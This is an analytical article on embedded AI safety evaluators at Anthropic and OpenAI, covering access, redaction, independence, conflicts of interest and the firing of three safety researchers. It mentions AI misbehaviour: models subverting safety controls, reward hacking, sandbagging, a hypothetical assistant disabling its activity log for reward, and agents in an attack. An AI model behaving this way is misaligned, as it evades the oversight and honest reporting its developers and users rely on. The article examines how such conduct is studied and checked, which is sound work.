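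Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. METR said in a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report will also describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

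These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that evaluators can challenge in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and would need permission to publish any flaw it finds. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

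Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects that six people who must read the internal reviews, training documents and incident reports while also designing their own tests will spend most of their time keeping up.

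The Hugging Face inquiry supports him, since its investigators had this trouble. METR's team at Anthropic can reduce the problem for common failures by reading a random sample of records. But such a sample will usually miss a rare breach, as it would have with Irregular's logs. To find rare breaches, METR has to rely on good searches, automated tools and employees who tell it where to look.

### OpenAI's four agreements

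On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised them some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the people responsible for the work. How much each evaluator gets depends on the question it is investigating.

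Apollo Research wants to know whether models try to subvert their own safety controls or those of their successors. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes four areas of study: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens while OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News) reports that Apollo will be able to query *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved partway through training. Apollo will also see the results of reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for doing tasks well, along with any available rewards and reasoning.

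Evaluators can use such records to learn things they can't learn from the finished model. Suppose the email assistant sometimes switches off its activity log. An outside tester could show this, but an embedded evaluator might discover from the training records that the assistant had earned higher rewards in tasks where it switched off the log, because the log slowed it down. The developer would then know which part of the training to change.

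METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run under OpenAI's terms, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which would be a good time to check the repairs from the summer.

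Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the developer wanted. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks on site from early December, and can try some of their own tests on the available models. They can ask for more access as they go, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This is a good rule because it makes OpenAI's refusals public.

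Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they compute an answer. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He seems right, though such work can be very useful. Of the four, Goodfire can probably get its findings most directly to people who can act on them, and its role resembles purple teaming more than an audit.

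The table compares the 2026 arrangements. A dash marks a point on which there is little public detail.

| Arrangement | People and time | Systems open and closed | Conversations with staff | How findings reach engineers | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI | Three people, six days | Open: a large volume of material on the incident | — | — | Public report |
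| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Two people, 21 July to 11 August | Open: internal code and documentation, on OpenAI's devices and premises only | Some technical staff | 61-page private report | Broad summary; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Open: roughly what risk assessment teams see. Closed: customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | — | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question in public |
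| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Open: selected models, checkpoints, code and training data. Closed: anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods | Staff whom OpenAI selects | — | Two public reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them |
| METR at OpenAI | — | Open: checkpoints, test results and monitoring records from one training run | — | — | Public findings after redaction |
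| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Open: a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents. Closed: whatever else OpenAI declines to show | — | OpenAI gets the report before release; a board committee gets the unredacted version | Public report without results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Open: model internals | — | Directly to OpenAI's researchers | Publishes as the work progresses |

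If everyone worked every available weekday, the Hugging Face inquiry took 18 person-days and the summer pilot took 32, while Apollo's six people could put in about 500 over four months. That would give Apollo time to follow up on unexpected results, and perhaps to retest a fix.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, and Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redaction to it. This may be useful because an evaluator who can go to the board doesn't have to depend on the manager whose product she has criticised. Some of the red-teamers interviewed by Ren and colleagues worked under bosses who wanted the defenders to win, and they seem to have had nobody else to tell.

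OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before they are published. This is one of seven principles for outside assessors that the company published in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay follows the logic of coordinated disclosure and is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding about the company's conduct. If an evaluator discovers that nobody read the monitor's warnings for a month, publishing this soon afterwards gives attackers little they could use.

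### How a conversation becomes a published finding

Suppose an engineer tells the embedded evaluator over lunch that the company switched off the email assistant's attachment filter for three weeks last spring because it was slowing everything down. None of the documents the evaluator has read mention this. Under terms like Apollo's, several conditions have to be met before the public can learn about it.

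OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak with, though Apollo can suggest candidates, UA.News reports. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be brought in before they have a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio.

A list can leave out the right person even if the company has nothing to hide. If three out of 100 engineers know about the filter and the company picks ten names at random, there is about a 73% chance that the list includes none of the three. A real company would choose people who know the subject under study, which should work well for the questions an evaluator planned to ask but won't help much with problems that neither side expected. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees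 matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

The rule about unlisted employees probably does more damage than the list itself. Having the company join the conversation may deter an engineer who thinks his manager ignored a warning, but not one with good news.

If the evaluator hears about the filter from an engineer, she can publish that information only if she has independent evidence or a formal attestation from the company that it is correct. Apollo described this rule in a thread that Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

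The evaluator should treat the engineer's remark as a tip. She could look for a record of how the filter was set in the spring, and if she finds one, she no longer needs the attestation. If the record is in a system she can't access, she depends on the company to share it. If the company declines, her readers will learn that she couldn't confirm something, but they may not learn that customers went without a filter for three weeks.

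Attestation can catch errors, since the engineer might have misremembered, or the filter might have been off only on a test server. An official statement is also better evidence than a remark over lunch, and the company can't later dismiss it as gossip. But the company has most reason to decline when the remark is both true and embarrassing. OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable. It is less clear what would count as a good reason to refuse an attestation.

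A developer may seek redactions to an embedded evaluator's report. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so how much Transluce can publish depends heavily on how OpenAI uses this right. Transluce can still tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Anthropic's categories for redaction are narrower, which gives METR a firmer basis for objecting.

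Transluce also can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a serious gap, because the risks of internal use were one of Apollo's main reasons for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an internal model, OpenAI and the board committee would know, but the public would hear only about the released models, on which the same tests might seem to work much better.

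Evaluators' rights to discuss redactions improved over the year. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed from their summer report, whereas Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affect theirs. Such explanations help readers judge a report, provided the evaluators specify which conclusions the missing evidence would have supported.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

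On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. He was responding to a similar pledge by Anthropic. When OpenAI announced its four agreements two months later, many AI safety researchers said the terms fell far short of that promise.

Von Arx objected that the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that someone who may speak only with approved colleagues and can't read their messages is hardly like an employee. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, added that OpenAI often approves each member of the evaluators' teams and sets different terms for each organisation.

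Tomek Korbak, another critic, was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and was one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He argued that evaluators need employee-level access rather than being hired for a specific job. He may hold a grudge over his dismissal, but few people were better placed to know what outside evaluators lacked.

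OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. A spokesperson told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, wrote that the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, choosing those most important for assessing safety claims.

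The critics are right that the agreements don't meet the wording of Altman's promise. Transluce says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo had called for employee-equivalent access in September, but in November it accepted narrower access, which it described as an ambitious first step. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks highly of the evaluators, but he also concludes that the promise hasn't been met. He notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, in which it and other companies accepted independent assessments, and did not mention Altman's promise.

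OpenAI's point about standards is true only in a narrow sense. The evaluators' standard, AEF-1, already existed, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. Anthropic had also announced its agreement with METR a month earlier, so OpenAI had at least one closer arrangement to copy.

How much the missing access matters depends on what an evaluator is trying to find out. To determine whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo needs the rewards and the model's reasoning far more than it needs Slack, and it is getting them. Slack would matter much more for finding out whether engineers had noticed the subversion and whether anyone listened to them. OpenAI's terms therefore seem better suited to evaluating models than the company, although the Hugging Face incident gave people reason to worry about both.

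It is also unclear how many of the four can interview staff. OpenAI says assessors' resources include discussions with its researchers and engineers, which sounds broader than Von Arx's count of two. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can speak to researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Transluce's published terms don't mention such interviews, and they describe approval of Transluce's own staff instead. The reporter may have confused the two kinds of approval, or Transluce may have left the interviews out of its published terms.

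Comparing only the closest arrangement at each company favors Anthropic. Including SecureBio makes the comparison less favorable, because SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, while Apollo and Transluce can publish their own conclusions about OpenAI, subject to redaction.

### METR's October proposals

METR's requests are a more useful measure than the word "employee-like". According to CNA, METR proposed on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. That month METR also published a proposal for assessing the alignment of unreleased models. Under it, evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's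 simulation tools.

METR's definition is better than a general promise of "employee-like" access because it specifies the right employee to compare with. Companies don't show everything to every employee, so a developer making only a general promise could call almost any access "employee-like" by choosing a junior enough employee.

Anthropic gave METR most of what it proposed. METR's access resembles that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, who presumably study similar questions, and it can publish without approval and dispute redactions openly. The clearest shortfall is the ban on information about model architecture, since someone inside the company who studied how a model behaves would probably know how it was built. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information, but this falls short of a right to private interviews because an employee may still wonder who will hear what he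 said. The proposals came out only a day before the announcement, so METR may have based some of them on terms Anthropic had already accepted.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the work would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal for alignment assessments. METR can look for problems as it sees fit, but only in OpenAI's largest training run, and within limits on access and resources that the two sides have to agree on. The choice of run is sensible because the largest is a likely place to find new kinds of misbehaviour. But if a problem found there began in an earlier, smaller run, METR might have no way to trace it.

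Private interviews are where the terms of the other OpenAI agreements differ most from the proposals. Apollo's team can't have a substantive conversation with an unlisted employee without involving OpenAI, so such an employee can't raise a concern with the team privately. The terms are closer to the proposals when it comes to openness about limits, which Apollo and Transluce both secured.

The first full results from OpenAI's agreements are unlikely before 2027. Transluce's six weeks will end around mid-January, and Apollo's four months could not end before mid-March. On 28 November, Mowshowitz still hoped that OpenAI would use the pilots to move towards the access Altman had promised. The most concrete sign of this is a plan for Transluce to return in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but the two sides have not finalised the details.

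## What independence requires when evaluators and developers work closely

After four months in the offices of the email assistant's developer, an embedded evaluator knows more about the assistant's flaws than any outsider. She also has lunch with the engineers and hopes the company will invite her back. Readers of her report will want to know whether she is still independent. Independence can mean several things, and an evaluator can have some without the others.

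### Five parts of independence

| Part | What it means | How the assistant's developer could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The evaluator decides what to test and what counts as a failure | It lets her test invoices but not calendar invitations |
| Conclusions | She decides what the evidence means | It changes "high risk" to "moderate risk" in her report |
| Publication | She decides what the public learns, and when | It holds the report back until the next version is out |
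| Money | Her income doesn't depend on the developer | It hints at a larger contract next year |
| Selection | Someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator | It picks her because last year's evaluator was too harsh |

Transluce's pilot at OpenAI has some of these elements of independence but lacks others. Transluce controls the conclusions of its report and takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. But OpenAI has to approve each member of the team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. OpenAI can also restrict what Transluce publishes.

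OpenAI's agreements gave evaluators considerable freedom over method but very little over publication. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that outside teams applied their own methods to early versions of its models and that no payment depended on the results. But the contract excerpts it published required its written approval before publication. One excerpt also made the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator could have been unable to tell anyone what she found or why she was keeping quiet. Another let researchers publish results from public versions of a model without approval, and most of its confidentiality duties lapsed after two years.

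Evaluators sometimes give up control of the method for practical reasons. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could make them. Few outsiders have the equipment to do this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its experiments rather than run their own. It recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest, so readers could at least see where OpenAI and the assessors had disagreed.

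Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's control over the method, but it doesn't show that OpenAI controls the conclusions. Readers who are told only that the assessment is "not independent" may dismiss findings that the evaluators reached freely.

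### The argument for distance

The argument for keeping evaluators at a distance is that they depend on developers for access, pay or future work, and people who depend on a company tend to soften or hide findings that would upset it. On this view, working closely with the company increases the dependence and makes the evaluator a weaker check.

There is good evidence that evaluators depend on developers. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". Developers also depend on evaluators to some extent, since a developer that has just had a serious incident needs someone credible to investigate it. It would also have to explain itself if it dropped a well-known evaluator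 after a harsh report, though it could drop a new, unknown one without explanation.

The best evidence that dependence affects reports comes from METR and Redwood Research, two evaluators who took part in the Hugging Face inquiry. They told Reuters that they had changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

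This unusually candid disclosure shows that the prospect of losing access can influence a report even when the evaluator takes no money. It doesn't show that METR and Redwood softened their conclusion, and the report was not gentle, since it revealed that about 700 agents took part in an attack. But emphasis and tone matter when most people read only the summary. Comparing the first draft with the published version would show how much the emphasis and tone changed.

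Financial auditors have faced a similar problem for much longer, because companies pay for the audits of their own accounts. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from consulting and other services for the energy company Enron than from auditing it. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. In 2002, US law barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, and made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. One scandal isn't enough to tell how often such ties compromise an audit. The reform is still a useful precedent because it let companies keep paying their auditors but limited what else the auditors could sell them and changed who hired the auditors.

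The weakest step of the argument is the last, that closeness makes evaluators more dependent on developers. An evaluator working remotely needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model just as much as one working in its office. But closeness does breed familiarity, and an evaluator who has shared an office with a monitoring team for four months will find it harder to write that the team was careless. Bank supervisors rotate their resident examiners, which can limit such attachments without giving up access, and AI evaluators could do the same.

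Evaluators who work closely with a developer can still report findings that reflect badly on its training. Apollo Research reports that its earlier joint work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what their graders preferred over what users had asked for. But Apollo has also helped OpenAI test methods for preventing the behaviour Apollo is now looking for, so it may be slow to notice weaknesses in an approach it helped to develop.

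### What distant evaluators miss

An evaluator who works at a distance from the developer can write freely but may have little evidence to write about. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model, it had limited access to information that it considered important for interpreting the results. It also warned that its test was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. METR therefore lacked the evidence to draw firm conclusions, which made its independence less useful. The Future of Life Institute uses this case to argue for deeper access.

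In the Hugging Face inquiry, according to Reuters, the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. An investigator who received one batch of files and never returned might have based the whole report on the incomplete set. Being on the premises helped the investigators learn more, but they still had to rely on OpenAI to fill the gaps.

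Whether it is worse for an evaluator to soften her findings or to miss a problem depends on what the evaluation is for. Suppose an evaluator embedded with the developer discovers that an assistant's attachment filter was off for three weeks. She tells the engineers exactly what happened, but her public report says only that there were "some gaps in monitoring". The public learns too little, but the engineers can fix the problem. If a distant evaluator who can't see the logs never finds out about the filter, nobody fixes it. For repairs, then, a close evaluator who is a little too polite is usually better than an outspoken one without access to the logs. But if a regulator or customer has only the public report to go on, that politeness could do real damage.

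A developer can use both embedded and outside evaluators so that each can check the other. If an embedded evaluator reports that the assistant resists malicious invoices, a university group with safe harbour protection can try a few hundred on the released product. Outsiders can also keep their tests secret more easily than someone who works on the developer's laptop.

### The October negotiations over publication

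In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters anonymously that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

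The companies feared that evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. One of the people said the talks had covered having employees watch the embedded teams as they worked and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both precautions could keep secrets from leaking, but each would somewhat reduce independence. Engineers would speak less freely in front of an observer, and an evaluator who can work for only one developer at a time has more to lose if that developer ends the arrangement.

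Redaction is a less drastic precaution, but another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a training method that rewarded speed might have taught the email assistant to switch off its activity log. The method may be a trade secret, but it also explains the flaw. If the developer removes it from the report, readers learn that the assistant hides its activity but can't judge whether the next version will too.

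Anthropic replied that the claim about seeking significant control did not accurately describe *all* of its discussions with independent evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

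The agreements signed since then broadly match these replies. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings but kept one over SecureBio's. OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce for redactions but can't block their reports, which is a real change from its 2025 contracts. The signed terms don't show what either company was asking for on 5 October, however, and neither company flatly denied the sources' account in its reply. The companies may have changed their terms because evaluators objected, or they may only have opened with a demand they expected to drop.

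Anthropic controls new firms most tightly because it doesn't yet know whether it can trust them with secrets. But these firms also have the most reason to please Anthropic, and one that hopes to win wider access later will hesitate to dispute a paragraph now. A fixed end to the trial period would help, as would a rule that Anthropic can refuse approval only to protect confidential information.

### Payment and other business

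Anthropic chose Accenture, which has a large commercial stake in Anthropic's success, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic announced on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but it believes the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

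Accenture and Anthropic already had other business together. In December 2025 they had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps large companies adopt Claude, and Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluations mentioned this relationship as a possible conflict of interest.

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on embedded evaluation, which later had more than 200 signatories. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, and that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with them. It allows payment that doesn't depend on the findings. Faculty's fee could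 therefore be acceptable, but a joint business group with 30,000 trained staff seems clearly significant.

The letter is right that Accenture's other business is a bigger concern than the fee. If Faculty reported that Claude leaked its users' files, Accenture would have to explain the finding to clients it had just persuaded to adopt Claude. It would have a reason to prefer a milder report even if Anthropic never complained. This conflict remains even if Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI informs the evaluations, as Anthropic plausibly argues. It also remains even though a company as large as Accenture may survive a quarrel with Anthropic more easily than a small nonprofit would. Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping the evaluators' pay and promotion separate from its Claude sales, and by publishing how it does so.

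Some of the letter's signatories also have a stake in it, including the chief executive of Transluce and staff at METR and SecureBio, who all signed in a personal capacity. A rule against other commercial business would exclude some large consulting firms and leave more of the work to organisations like theirs. The rule is still reasonable, and it is close to the one US law has imposed on financial auditors since 2002.

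METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing payment, but people still question its independence. According to AFP, critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed, NPR reports, that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people involved in one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with AI company employees. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs potential bias against the skills a project needs.

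Such ties are hard to avoid in so small a field. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. A ban on every personal tie would exclude many of the people who understand the models. Disclosure is weaker but practical, and METR could also bar anyone from an evaluation if they have a close friend on the team under review.

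An evaluator that refuses payment must still negotiate the other parts of its independence. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's conclusions before METR approved the final text.

The possibility of an acquisition can affect an evaluator's independence even if no sale takes place. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values being a separate company, but the owners of any evaluator that might receive such an offer have a reason to stay on good terms with the likely buyer.

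If several developers paid into a common fund and someone else distributed the money, no single developer could cut off funding to an evaluator that had criticised it. But the fund's managers would also have to be independent, and the developers would still control access to their models. If the fund made multi-year grants, evaluators could count on funding even after an unflattering report, as requested in the letter.

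### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator can be fully independent and still learn little if the developer's employees are afraid to talk to her. Around early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, METR's contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing its ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

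Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had needed the access for earlier work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's reporting, includes all three accounts.

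OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired had more than once violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not said publicly what information was involved. METR declined to comment.

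These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside group, that work was presumably part of it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* also quotes a passage in which the Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI and the two men therefore seem to agree that their contact with outsiders played some part. They disagree about whether it broke the rules, and the public can't settle that without knowing what anyone shared. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the firings that it can't legally discuss, or it may have used a minor breach to get rid of critics.

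Whoever is right, an engineer who has read these accounts will probably say less to the next evaluator. He knows that three colleagues lost their jobs and that at least two of them had worked with outside safety organisations, but he doesn't know which conversations were forbidden. The three warned of this effect in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo it shared with the press, OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

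OpenAI already had a policy, published in January, that protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety (OpenAI, 2026). But engineers who answer an evaluator's questions about a training run aren't necessarily raising a concern, so they may not know whether the policy covers them. The evaluators' open letter asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff and protection from retaliation for the evaluators, but it doesn't mention protection for the staff who talk to them. A short written list of what employees may tell an embedded evaluator, with someone to ask about borderline cases, would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

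Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR six weeks later.

### What laws and accords change

Almost everything evaluators have gained in 2026 depends on agreements that a developer can decline to renew. The White House accord of September does little to change this. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reports. But the one-page accord is voluntary and doesn't say how to conduct the reviews, so a company could satisfy it while choosing and paying the evaluator and editing the evaluator's report.

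Illinois had adopted a law on AI audits in July, so NPR's statement that no law requires outside evaluations was a little too sweeping. When a law requires an audit, a developer can no longer respond to an unwelcome report by doing without auditors. It can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, unless the law also limits who chooses the auditor or requires the company to explain a change. Requiring audits may not produce much red-teaming either, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures without attacking a model.

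California's approach, a registry of auditors, mainly affects how auditors are selected. Customers and regulators can use a public registry to see who does this work, and it could discourage misconduct if auditors can be removed from it. But registration doesn't entitle an evaluator to enter a developer's building or publish what she finds there.

According to Libnanews' *Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls*, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. Developers may do all the testing themselves, since the Act only recommends outside evaluators. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and an evaluator can cite its promise of "appropriate" access when a developer offers only four days of access through a chat window.

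Courts can go further than any of these arrangements, but usually only after something has gone wrong. According to ITPro, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath, including those the company would not have put on an evaluator's list.
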